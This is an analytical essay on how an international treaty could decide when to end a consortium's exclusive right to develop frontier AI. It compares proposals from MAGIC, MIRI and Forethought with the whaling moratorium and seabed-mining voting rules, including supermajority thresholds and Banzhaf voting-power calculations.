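# Who should certify the end of an international AI development monopoly

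## What certifying the end of an AI development monopoly means

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would give one international consortium the sole right to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Governments would set up the consortium by treaty and forbid companies and other states to build such systems. Agreements often define frontier AI by the computing power used to train a system. This prohibition, or exclusivity, would not cover ordinary AI products, which would stay on the market.

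Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that most proposals to limit AI development foresee an end, but that the mechanism for reaching it "has received little attention". Someone would have to formally find that the conditions for lifting exclusivity hold. That finding is certification, and whoever has the authority to make it is the certifying body.

### Why some authors want a single developer

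*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), is an early and strict proposal of this type. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but roughly means AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work.

The argument for a centralised facility is that auditors who examine a finished model may come too late, because a system can gain capabilities quickly during training. According to this argument, overseers need to watch the training and be able to abort it, and only a centralised facility allows control that close. The facility has to come with a ban on all other advanced development, or the dangerous work would continue elsewhere.

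They also argue that competition discourages safety. Safer designs carry a "safety tax" because a developer that keeps its system off the Internet, or gives it less computing power, ends up with a less capable and less attractive product. When laboratories compete, those with safer systems lose customers to those with unsafe ones, which cannot happen to a sole developer.

These arguments imply different tests for ending the monopoly. If it exists because nobody can oversee training in several places at once, it is no longer justified once inspectors can do so. If it exists because competition makes developers less cautious, it remains justified, however good inspection becomes, until safe systems are as cheap and capable as unsafe ones or common rules bind every competitor. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say which argument their case mainly relies on. They also do not rule out that an inspectorate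 with continuous access to a handful of laboratories could oversee training just as well, so the weakest step in their case is the one from close oversight to a single developer.

The first of MAGIC's four characteristics would be exclusivity. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run above a set amount of computation. In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. Members would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. In a note, the researchers sketch a version with two thresholds. National authorities would monitor and audit developers above the lower threshold and prohibit training by default above the higher one.

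The consortium would also be safety-focused. Its researchers would begin with systems about as capable as the largest of 2023, redesign them so that people can interpret them and set bounds on what they do, and only then move slowly to more capable ones. It would be highly secure, with computers cut off from the Internet, compartmentalized work for scientists, prison for those who disclose secrets, and contracts that bar staff from similar projects after they leave. Finally, it would be collective, in that every state could join and members would share the scientific and economic returns.

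The proposed security rules would affect certification because they would require the consortium to vet its research before sharing it with outside scientists, even those from member countries. The people who know most about whether the danger has passed would then be the least free to discuss it, and a member state's own experts might have to work from evidence the consortium had selected.

The paper does not specify who may end the exclusivity. It does describe several points at which somebody must judge whether a system is safe. If the consortium cannot prove its models safe, it stops building and waits for new evidence. It must check scientific results for risks before it releases them. Research may move on to powerful general-purpose systems once the earlier ones "are deemed to be sufficiently safe", but the paper does not specify who decides this. All of these judgements govern what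 the consortium itself does next, not whether a company in California or Shenzhen may train its own large model.

The only boundary change the authors foresee would tighten the ban. As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to reach the same capability, so the threshold would have to fall over time and the ban would cover smaller training runs. Their historical precedents offer little guidance on ending a monopoly. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries phased out a group of chemicals, and nobody had to decide when full production could resume.

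The gap is partly deliberate. The paper sets aside both the political feasibility of a moratorium and the legislative rules for enforcing it, and describes its aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". Later proposals are clearer that the restriction should end. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until proper safeguards exist, potentially for decades. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) favours a short monopoly with a structure borrowed from the satellite organisation Intelsat.

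### Three acts in one decision

A decision to open frontier development to others contains three separate acts, and a single body need not perform them all.

Certification requires someone to find out what current systems can do, whether the consortium's safety methods still work when another laboratory applies them, and whether inspectors could detect a dangerous training run in time to stop it. These are factual questions, although the evidence may be thin, and people with technical skill and access to the systems are best placed to answer them.

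Somebody then has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose the experts estimate a one in two hundred chance that opening will lead to a catastrophe within ten years. Further measurement can't settle whether that is low enough. The answer depends on questions on which experts have no special authority: what people would gain from opening, who would bear the harm, and how dangerous it is to leave so much power with the consortium.

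Somebody also has to give the decision legal effect. Until a vote, a signature or a ruling changes the law, a company that trains a frontier system breaks it, whatever the experts have concluded. In a scheme such as MAGIC, this would take two steps, because governments enforce the ban through national orders to cloud providers. After the consortium's members decided to end the ban, each government would still have to withdraw its own order.

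Problems arise when fact-finding and decision-making are combined without anyone noticing. A panel that reports that frontier AI is now "safe" has already decided how much risk is tolerable, but presents that decision as a measurement. Governments that control both the fact-finding and the final choice can adjust the findings to support the choice they want.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post from late 2026, runs into the same difficulty. The company proposes that developers should pass successive capability thresholds only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Capability would be measured by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. This much is fact-finding. But OpenAI also concedes that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", and it leaves to society the question of how far AI should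 exceed human intelligence. It does not propose who would exercise that judgement or how society would give its answer.

### Early opening, late opening and the default rule

A hypothetical case illustrates the possible errors. Nine states have founded a consortium and banned frontier AI development outside it. Under their agreement, the monopoly ends once others can develop frontier AI without unacceptable danger. After six years, some members ask to end it. They point out that the consortium's safety methods have worked on its own systems for two years. The remaining members reply that no laboratory with weaker security and impatient investors has tried those methods.

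If the doubters are right and the nine states open anyway, they make the error of early opening, which is ending exclusivity while it is still dangerous to do so. If the danger had instead passed in the fourth year and the states keep the monopoly until the ninth, they make the error of late opening. For five years the world goes without the research and competition that other developers would have supplied, and one organisation keeps sole control of a powerful technology without a good reason.

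Opening AI development too early is easier to detect than opening it too late. An early opening may lead to an accident, and governments cannot easily recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. A late opening causes no such accident, and nobody can identify the medicine that an excluded laboratory would have found, so a consortium could continue making this mistake for years without clear evidence of it. A certifying body also has to trade one error against the other, because with the same evidence, a stricter standard of proof makes early opening less likely and late opening more likely.

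The nine states may also fail to agree, in which case the default rule determines whether exclusivity continues. Suppose any decision requires a two-thirds majority, or six votes, and five states want to end exclusivity while four want to keep it. If exclusivity continues until six states vote to end it, the monopoly stays, because only five will. If exclusivity instead lapses after six years unless six states vote to renew it, the monopoly ends, even though the states are divided in the same way.

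### The candidates

Nobody has yet had to certify the end of an AI monopoly, so the evidence on who should do it comes mostly from draft treaties and from older institutions that face comparable decisions. The table below lists the main candidates and the advantage each might bring.

| Candidate | What it is supposed to be good at |
|---|---|
| Member states, one vote each | Giving every member equal standing, including those that share the risk but paid little towards the project |
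| Member states, votes weighted by contribution | Keeping the states that supply the money and computing power inside the agreement |
| An independent scientific panel | Technical competence, at some distance from governments and from the consortium |
| The consortium's own leadership | First-hand knowledge of the systems and of how the safety methods fail |
| One official advised by experts | Speed, and a named person who answers for the decision |
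| Expert assessment followed by a vote | Keeping the facts apart from the choice, and leaving the choice to governments |
| An international court | Applying conditions that states agreed in advance, and giving reasons |
| States and publics outside the consortium | Speaking for people who bear the consequences and gain nothing from the monopoly |

Many of these candidates suit one of the three acts better than the others. A scientific panel can find facts but has a weak claim to decide what risk other people should run. A court can rule on whether a condition holds if the condition is written precisely enough for judges to apply. An agreement could therefore combine several candidates. For example, the nine states might ask a panel for the facts, vote on the risk themselves, and let a court hear complaints about the procedure.

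### Where matters stand in December 2026

No international consortium has an exclusive right to develop frontier AI, but people in the industry have discussed the idea. In October 2026, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had described three paths to his employees.

One of the paths Sam Altman outlined leads to an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors the use of nuclear energy. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026), this body would audit the most powerful systems before their release and control the worldwide use of computing power. Altman called another path the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The leading laboratories would merge into one organisation or work through it, much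 as European countries share the physics laboratory CERN. The organisation would supply models to the participating nations, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). On the third path, which Altman called "terrible", the first company to build AI that can improve itself uses its economic power to cut rivals off from the chips they need. Altman reportedly favours the inspectorate, and Infobae reports that OpenAI plans to settle on a path within a year.

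Of these, only the merger resembles the consortium in the MAGIC proposal, and even a merger would create a monopoly only if governments also banned all other developers. An inspectorate would let several developers keep working, so there would be no monopoly to end. A dominant company would hold its monopoly without any treaty, and nobody would have an agreed right to end it. Neither The News International nor Inc. Russia, which gives a fuller account of the talk, mentions a time limit for the merged organisation or a procedure for dissolving it.

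Hassabis has lately proposed something more modest, a standards body under US leadership that would vet models before release and slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are preparing a similar organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, for launch around the turn of the year, although Inc. Russia reports that they have not agreed on key points. Meta and Nvidia oppose it, arguing that it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors. The same suspicion would be more justified if the members of a monopoly decided when it ended.

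OpenAI's more recent public position points away from a merger. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote the post on human control, which was published after an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist on 22 November. They call for an industry in which many companies can succeed and none emerges as the sole winner.

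Governments have begun to build a joint laboratory, though without a monopoly. Seven European states and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative on 2 December 2026, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that a consortium of states, open to further members, will own a non-profit laboratory, which is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027 with more than a billion euros in money, computing time and engineering support for its first phase. As in MAGIC, states would pool computing power and jointly own a developer. But Libnanews mentions no exclusive right, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the initiative aims to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, which implies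 that those providers will continue to operate.

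## A vote in which every member state counts equally

The simplest way to decide when exclusivity ends is to give each member of the consortium one vote. Older international bodies have used this rule for comparable decisions, with some requiring every member to agree and others requiring a supermajority, such as two thirds or three quarters.

### Why states have a claim to decide

The main argument for equal votes on how much risk to accept is that states don't bear the risk of ending the monopoly early in proportion to what they paid. A country that supplied one per cent of the consortium's budget would not face one per cent of the danger, because a system that escaped control could harm people anywhere.

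A public statement of late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, called for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely, together with "strong public buy-in". Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies extreme risks from AI, cite the statement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A scientific panel could report whether the consensus existed, but it could hardly consent on the public's behalf. Governments have a better claim to do so, although that claim is weak for governments that do not answer to their voters.

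States must also enforce the decision. If a panel refused to certify while several governments believed the danger had passed, those governments would have to punish their own companies under a rule they no longer supported, and they would probably enforce it badly. A vote shows in advance which governments still support the ban.

Finally, governments resist being bound by judgements they did not help make. The history of seabed mining, described below, provides unusually direct evidence of this.

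These arguments for a vote of states do not extend to fact-finding. Few foreign ministries can tell whether a safety method works, and a delegation may trade its vote for a loan or a fishing agreement. Equal voting also lets states with no AI industry outvote the states whose chips and laboratories the agreement restricts.

### Unanimity in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft is a full treaty text that relies on unanimity. It would impose a halt rather than create a monopoly. No party could train a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations or let anyone in its jurisdiction do so, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. The draft's voting rules are still relevant to a consortium, because someone would have to decide when to lift the restrictions.

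An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Every new measure would need the council's consensus. A separate technical body would track chips, monitor training and propose changes to the limits. The council would appoint the technical body's head, the Director-General, and could recall them. Any council member could veto the technical body's decisions. Each training run in the monitored range would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

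This equality is between only two states. Other parties could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, and the council could invite some of them to its debates, but they would have no vote. The paper's two reasons are that power over the agreement should reflect which countries lead in AI, and that a treaty is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to agree. The second reason explains why the paper combines unanimity with a very small council, since each new member would add a veto. The drawback is that most of the countries exposed to the risk would have no say in accepting it.

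If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the computing thresholds, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it by consensus, so any one council member could keep it from becoming permanent. For example, if a new technique made training runs of 10²³ operations dangerous, the Director-General could lower the limit, but the old limit would return after thirty days if the United States approved the change and China did not.

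The paper presents consensus as a defence against short-term pressure to relax the rules, but consensus also makes them harder to tighten, and a fixed limit may grow weaker over time. The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in four years a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a system that today requires about 8 × 10²⁵. The draft would ban much of the research behind this trend, so the real decline should be slower, but the paper predicts some progress that nobody can stop. A deadlocked council could therefore leave the limit unchanged while its practical effect shrank.

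#### What would have to be true before the restrictions ended

The MIRI authors suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions, while leaving the details open to debate:

- a strong research field in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, with a record of solving such problems over several years;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
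- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
- a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with caution.

They add that world leaders may also want solutions to unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability. Considering these problems would widen the decision well beyond what alignment researchers can assess.

The fourth condition is directly relevant to the consortium. If a single global project had to exist before the halt ended, something much like a monopoly could replace the halt, and states would then also have to decide when to let others in. The paper does not say whether its proposed project would be the only one allowed.

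The conditions appear in the explanation of the plan but not in the treaty articles on amendment and duration. Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration, and Article XIV lets an amendment take effect once the council reaches consensus. The council could therefore lift the restrictions before the conditions were met, or keep the restrictions after everyone agreed that the conditions had been met. No one would have the task of certifying whether the conditions were met.

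Under the proposal, the technical body could also exempt particular activities, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and allow training runs above the main limit under its supervision. An exemption would stand unless a council member vetoed it, so it would not need active agreement, which is harder to obtain.

#### Leaving the agreement

A state that could not persuade the others to lift the restrictions might consider leaving. Article XV allows withdrawal on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered a country's supreme interests. During that year, the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it worked towards superintelligence after leaving, it could still face sanctions, cyber operations and, as a last resort, military strikes.

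Withdrawal would therefore not give a frustrated state the freedom it sought through its proposal. This makes the reverse veto, one member's power to keep a measure in force by blocking the decision to end it, very strong on paper. Its actual strength would depend on whether others could enforce the exit terms against the United States or China. The paper acknowledges this difficulty. North Korea left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, and the sanctions that followed did not stop its programme.

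### Three quarters of the votes: the whaling moratorium

States in the International Whaling Commission imposed a restriction by supermajority and promised to review it. Governments created the commission through a 1946 treaty, which the Dutch government's legal database, Overheid.nl, reproduces as *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst* (1946). Each member government has one vote, and a simple majority settles ordinary questions. Action under Article V, which covers changes to the treaty's Schedule of catch quotas and other detailed rules, needs three quarters of the members voting, as the California Coastal Commission explains in *Opposition to International Whaling Commission proposal* (2010).

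The commission met in Brighton from 19 to 24 July 1982, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1982), a circular to member governments. It voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to stop commercial whaling. Because the rule counts only votes for and against, the proposal needed 24 of 32 votes. It would have failed if two of its supporters had voted against it.

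The new paragraph, printed in *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, set commercial catch limits for all whale stocks at zero, but only from the 1985/86 season on the open sea and the 1986 season near the coasts, "and thereafter". The commission would keep the provision under review, using the best scientific advice. It would comprehensively assess, by 1990 at the latest, how the decision had affected whale stocks and consider setting other limits.

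The commission thus committed itself to assess and consider, but not to decide, and it gave the zero limit no expiry date. If members completed the assessment and then disagreed, the limit stayed at zero. They could have written the moratorium for named seasons. In the same set of amendments, they revised a limit on baleen whales in the Southern Hemisphere by reference to the 1982/83 season. A moratorium written that way would have ended unless three quarters of the voting members renewed it.

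With 32 members voting, 24 supporters are needed to impose a moratorium, but nine are enough to keep one, because nine votes against a new catch limit leave only 23 in favour. If support for the moratorium stood anywhere between nine and 23, the commission could neither adopt nor lift it, and whatever was already in the Schedule would remain in force.

The commission also gave scientists an unclear role. California's coastal regulators attribute the vote to a global campaign that grew out of public outrage at commercial whaling, but the adopted text refers to stocks and scientific advice. A finding that a species had become plentiful would address a concern about stocks but not a moral objection to killing whales. Defenders of whaling argue that the text requires the commission to consider catch limits based on a scientific assessment, and they reject the view that it protects whales no matter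 how abundant they are. Disagreement about the moratorium continued long after the 1990 review date, and the International Court of Justice ruled on a whaling dispute in 2014.

An AI consortium could have the same problem if some members supported exclusivity because oversight is difficult and others because of competition between developers. Better inspection would satisfy only the first group. If the founders agreed on a reason for the ban and wrote it down, later voters would at least know what to ask the experts.

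When membership is open, equal voting also gives each side a reason to recruit new members, including countries with little interest in the subject. Any government that joins the whaling treaty gets a full vote, so the states that decide whether to lift a restriction may differ from those that imposed it. Hausenloy and colleagues would likewise open their AI consortium to every state. The consortium could limit recruitment by requiring several years of membership before a state could vote on exclusivity, but newcomers would then share the risk without a vote.

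The whaling case is weaker evidence on how cautious an AI vote should be. A commission that sets a catch limit too high can lower it for a later season, and some stocks will recover, but opening frontier AI too early may be impossible to correct.

### Article 155 and the power to bind a minority

The international system for seabed mining resembles an AI consortium more closely, because it includes an international body with its own operating company. Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority controls mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters. Its company, the Enterprise, was to work alongside states and private firms under contract with the Authority. The arrangement was not a monopoly, but some governments feared that it would become one.

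The negotiators knew that they were designing rules for an industry that did not yet exist, so they planned a review. Article 155, in the copy of the convention kept by the Timorese research organisation La'o Hamutuk, laid down the procedure:

1. Fifteen years after commercial production began, counted from 1 January of that year, the Authority's Assembly would call a conference of states.
2. The conference would examine whether the system had achieved its aims, including whether it had benefited humanity as a whole, shared the proceeds fairly and prevented anyone from monopolising the seabed.
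3. States would first try to agree on changes by consensus.
4. If they had not agreed after five years, they would have twelve months in which three quarters of the parties could adopt amendments.
5. Once three quarters of the parties had ratified the amendments, a further twelve months would pass, and the changes would then bind every party, including those that had voted against them.

The conference had to preserve the principle that the seabed is the common heritage of humanity, and its amendments could not affect rights under existing contracts. Even so, a quarter of the parties could be bound by a mining system they had never accepted. The procedure was also slow, since without consensus at least 21 years would pass between the start of production and the new rules.

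#### The American objection

The United States opposed the last step before the conference adopted the text. In January, President Ronald Reagan (1982) set out his conditions for supporting the treaty in *Statement on United States Participation in the Third United Nations Conference*. One was that no amendment should take effect without the participating states' approval, which for the United States included the Senate's consent.

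The United Nations' *168th Plenary meeting* (1982) records that the American delegate, Ratiner, then tried to change the article on 15 April. He proposed that amendments take effect only after every party had ratified them. He argued that the conference had spent years seeking each state's consent, and he saw no reason why a majority should later be able to change the system without it. He described that majority as two thirds of the parties, although the final text requires three quarters.

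Norway's delegate, Evensen, proposed a different solution on behalf of eleven developed countries. He accepted that the article was part of a wider bargain over the mining system, but said it was a serious obstacle to universal acceptance of the convention. His group wanted to delete the provision that bound states to amendments they had not ratified, so that a state could remain in the convention without accepting those amendments.

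The alternative to such a compromise was to leave. Oxman (1981), in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea*, had already assumed that the United States would do so if a new mining system took effect without its ratification.

Applied to an AI monopoly, the American version would give each member a reverse veto over opening. The eleven countries' version would let members that ratified the opening permit frontier development, while the others kept the ban at home. That arrangement may be tolerable for mining rules, but it would do little to protect a state that thought opening was dangerous, because its own companies would stay out of frontier AI while its population remained exposed to systems built elsewhere.

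The conference adopted the convention on 30 April with the binding rule in place, by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. In July Reagan announced that the United States would not sign. He called amendments without American approval "clearly incompatible" with the country's approach to such treaties (Reagan Library, 1982). He also objected to the forced transfer of private technology, the decision-making process and provisions that would discourage mining, so Article 155 alone cannot explain the refusal.

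Reagan also claimed that the countries that voted no or abstained accounted for more than 60 per cent of both the world's gross national product and contributions to the United Nations. These figures come from an opponent, but they illustrate the main weakness of equal voting, which is that a proposal can win by an enormous margin and still lack the support of the states whose money and technology the system needs.

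#### What replaced the review

States removed the procedure in 1994, before the fifteen years had begun to run. The Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) contains the new terms, under which the parts of Article 155 that set the review date, the consensus stage and the three-quarters vote no longer apply. The Assembly may now review the system at any time if the Authority's Council, a smaller body of 36 states, recommends it. Amendments go through the convention's ordinary procedures, and the protected principles and contract rights remain protected.

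The old timetable was flawed because it tied the review to the start of commercial mining, which might never have happened. The 1994 text refers to a "prolonged delay" in that industry. An AI agreement that promised a vote five years after the consortium first trained a system of a certain capability would have the same flaw, because the consortium could postpone the vote by not training one.

The 1994 agreement also changed how the Council votes. Important decisions need the support of two thirds of the members voting, but a majority in any one of four groups can block them. One group consists of major consumers or importers of the minerals, another of large investors in seabed mining, and another of major exporters. Each of these three groups has four members, so three states can block a decision. Developing countries elected to the other seats form the fourth group. Every state still has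 one vote, but the other members can no longer outvote the countries on which the industry depends.

The agreement makes approval the default for mining plans that the Authority's expert commission recommends. The Council must approve such a plan unless two thirds of those voting, including a majority in every group, reject it. If the Council does not decide within the set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. An AI agreement could use a similar rule to license laboratories one at a time after a favourable expert report. States would then need broad agreement to refuse a laboratory, and the quality of the expert report would matter far more than when states must vote in favour.

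### Imposing a restriction and lifting it

The effect seen in the whaling vote grows with the size of the required majority. The table shows this for the nine-state consortium from the earlier example, assuming that every member votes. The last column gives the levels of support for exclusivity at which the states could neither introduce nor end it.

| Majority required | Votes needed | Votes that can block | Support at which nothing changes |
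|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple majority | 5 | 5 | None |
| Two thirds | 6 | 4 | 4 or 5 states |
| Three quarters | 7 | 3 | 3 to 6 states |
| Unanimity | 9 | 1 | 1 to 8 states |

A high voting threshold makes a ban hard to adopt and, once adopted, hard to lift. Founders who demand unanimity because they fear a hasty restriction may therefore be unable to remove one that passes.

The agreement could require different majorities for imposing the ban and for lifting it. A state that opposes the ban but is outvoted must give up an activity, though it may be able to leave the agreement and resume. A state that is outvoted when it wants to keep the ban must live with what other countries then build, and leaving the agreement does not remove that danger. This favours requiring a larger majority to lift the ban than to impose it, unless members fear the consortium's power more than a rival laboratory's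 mistake. In that case, the same reasoning favours making the monopoly hard to keep.

The founders would need to settle the voting rule before the ban took effect. At that stage, a government does not know whether it will later want to end the monopoly or wait, and reluctant states can refuse to join until they are satisfied with the terms for ending it. Once the ban is in force, those who benefit from the voting rule can use it to block any change to the rule.

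## Votes weighted by contribution

A consortium could instead give more votes to members that supply more of its money, chips or other resources. Companies already do this by giving a shareholder with half the shares half the votes. Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, also weighted votes by contribution, and the research group Forethought has used it as the model for an AI consortium.

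### The case for giving large contributors more votes

The main argument for weighting votes by contribution is that the largest contributors would otherwise stay out. The United States could build frontier AI without a consortium, so it would give up a great deal by accepting the same vote as New Zealand. *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a forum copy of Forethought's draft, concedes in a footnote that an American majority underrepresents most of the world's population, but argues that the plan probably needs the United States, which would probably not accept less influence.

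American negotiators took the same view in talks over satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), they kept the talks away from the United Nations partly because they expected developing countries to insist on one vote per state. They bargained with a small group of allies instead and got weighted votes.

Weighting may also prevent decisions that the members cannot carry out. If small members outvoted the United States to keep exclusivity when it wanted to end the arrangement, the United States could withdraw its money and chips and let its own laboratories start training. Members are less likely to adopt a decision that collapses if their votes roughly match their power to undermine it in this way.

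Both arguments concern power, and neither implies that large contributors are better judges of risk. Contributions also create a conflict of interest. In Forethought's draft, votes and profits both follow equity, so the members with the most say over when the monopoly ends also profit most from prolonging it. The founders could weaken this incentive by capping the return on investment, so that members earned nothing from extra years of monopoly once they reached the cap.

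### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

In January 2026, Forethought published a plain-English treaty text for an organisation called Intelsat for AGI. Its author describes it as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. In the forum copy, the author also reports having grown more doubtful about an international project, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may solve the alignment problem. The draft is still worth examining because it specifies voting shares, so readers can work out their implications.

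The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations unless the consortium approved. They would divide the equity as follows.

| Holder | Share of equity | Right to vote |
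|---|---:|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Other countries, companies and individuals, who buy in stages | 23% | Countries only |

A country is in good standing if it has respected the training limit and not attacked members. Half of the 10 per cent would be divided equally among these countries and half according to population.

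A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. These include choosing the laboratory, deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone run it), enforcing the agreement and amending the treaty. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that this should make the plan more acceptable to Washington and less bureaucratic, because other countries would have meaningful influence over only a few decisions and the United States would run the project from day to day.

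To lift the ban altogether, members would presumably have to amend the treaty. The United States would then have a reverse veto, because the other members together hold at most 48 per cent of the votes and could not pass the amendment without it, even if they all wanted to lift the ban.

The United States might also be able to end the monopoly without an amendment. The consortium may change the computing limit as algorithms improve, and it may approve individual training runs by others. Neither power is on the list of major decisions, although the list may not be complete. If a simple majority is enough, the United States could raise the limit to 10³⁰ operations, which would let almost every laboratory resume development. It could also approve each American application as it arrived. Approved developers would have to accept oversight to check that their systems could not meaningfully automate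 AI research, but developers below a raised limit would not. Founders who want a two-thirds vote to be required for ending the monopoly would need to require one for using either of these powers.

### Which equity counts

Companies and individuals could buy equity but not vote. The draft does not specify whether their equity counts towards the total when members calculate two thirds, and the balance of power depends heavily on the answer.

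If companies buy the entire 23 per cent and only voting equity counts, the total falls from 100 points to 77. The United States then holds 52 of the 77 points, or 67.5 per cent of the votes, and can pass major decisions alone.

The reserved 10 per cent may also carry no votes. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members in good standing would have none. The board would also seat only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment, and countries would not pay for their reserved equity. If the reserved equity carries no votes, the total voting equity falls further. The table shows the American share of voting equity in each case.

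| Who buys the 23% | Reserved 10% votes? | Voting equity | US share of votes | Can the US pass major decisions alone? |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The United States has at least two thirds of the votes whenever the voting equity totals 78 points or less. Other countries can prevent this by buying slightly more than one of the 23 points for sale if the reserved equity carries votes, or more than 11 if it does not. The consortium would sell these points in stages, so the United States might control major decisions at the start, before anyone had bought any.

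The result is almost the opposite if members calculate two thirds from all 100 points. Suppose again that companies own all 23 points and that the reserved equity has no votes. The founders can then cast only 67 votes, and a major decision needs 66.7. The United States would have to persuade every founder that held more than a third of a point. If the eight divided their 15 points equally, each would have a veto.

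As a further safeguard, the draft's summary says major decisions would also need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. To end exclusivity, the United States would have to win over five of the other eight founders, and any four could block it. The treaty text in the appendix omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the vote share. Japan, Germany, Canada and the Netherlands could together prevent an opening they considered dangerous under the summary's rule, but might be unable to do so under the appendix.

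The founders would also have some technical checks. Their leaders would all have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If the technology allowed, the consortium would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two thirds. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project, but they would not stop it from letting private laboratories compete with the project.

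### How often a vote is decisive

A member with 20 per cent of the votes may have more or less than 20 per cent of the influence. The Banzhaf index measures influence by how often a member's vote is decisive. To calculate it, one lists every group of members with enough votes to pass a decision. A member is decisive in a group if the group would not have enough votes without it. If member *i* is decisive in *sᵢ* groups, its index is *sᵢ* divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

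If A has 52 votes in a consortium, B has 28 and C has 20, three groups can pass a decision under a two-thirds rule: A and B with 80 votes, A and C with 72, and all three with 100. A is decisive in all three, because none of them could pass a decision without its votes. B and C are each decisive only when acting with A alone, because when all three agree, A needs only one of them. A is therefore decisive three times and B and C once each, so B's eight additional votes give it no more influence than C has.

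| Votes required | Groups that can pass a decision | Index of A (52 votes) | Index of B (28 votes) | Index of C (20 votes) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| More than half | A; A and B; A and C; all three | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Two thirds | A and B; A and C; all three | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 85 per cent | All three | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

When decisions require 85 per cent of the votes, any member with more than 15 per cent has a veto. C alone could keep the monopoly in force, although it paid for only a fifth of the project. A large contributor that fears being outvoted might therefore accept a small share of the votes if the threshold is high enough.

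Voting power, as measured by the index, also depends heavily on the founders' condition in Forethought's summary. The figures here assume that companies buy all the equity on sale, that only voting equity counts and that the reserved equity has no votes. Without the condition, the United States passes every decision alone and has an index of 100 per cent. With it, a major decision needs the United States and at least five of the other eight founders. Ninety-three groups meet this test. The United States is decisive in all of them, and each other founder is decisive in 35. The American index falls to about 25 per cent, and each other founder has about 9 per cent.

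These figures reflect only the voting rules. The calculation treats every combination of members as equally likely, but countries that depend on American military protection may often vote with the United States. An index of 25 per cent is also misleading for a member that can block any decision alone.

### The promise of new terms after AGI

Forethought's treaty would be an interim arrangement. Members would make "definitive arrangements" no more than five years after the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had been developed.

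The draft defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Forethought's 2025 paper on Intelsat used an easier test, which covered only cognitive tasks and did not mention cost. Under the newer definition, AI that outperformed every scientist might still not count as AGI because it cost more than their salaries. The committee would therefore be answering a question about the labour market. Its finding would start a countdown but would not establish whether others could safely develop frontier AI.

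The draft does not specify who appoints the committee. Members that profited from the monopoly would have reason to prefer experts who were slow to recognise AGI. The 2045 limit restricts how much they could gain from a delay. It also avoids the weakness of the seabed-mining treaty, which tied its review to an event that might never happen.

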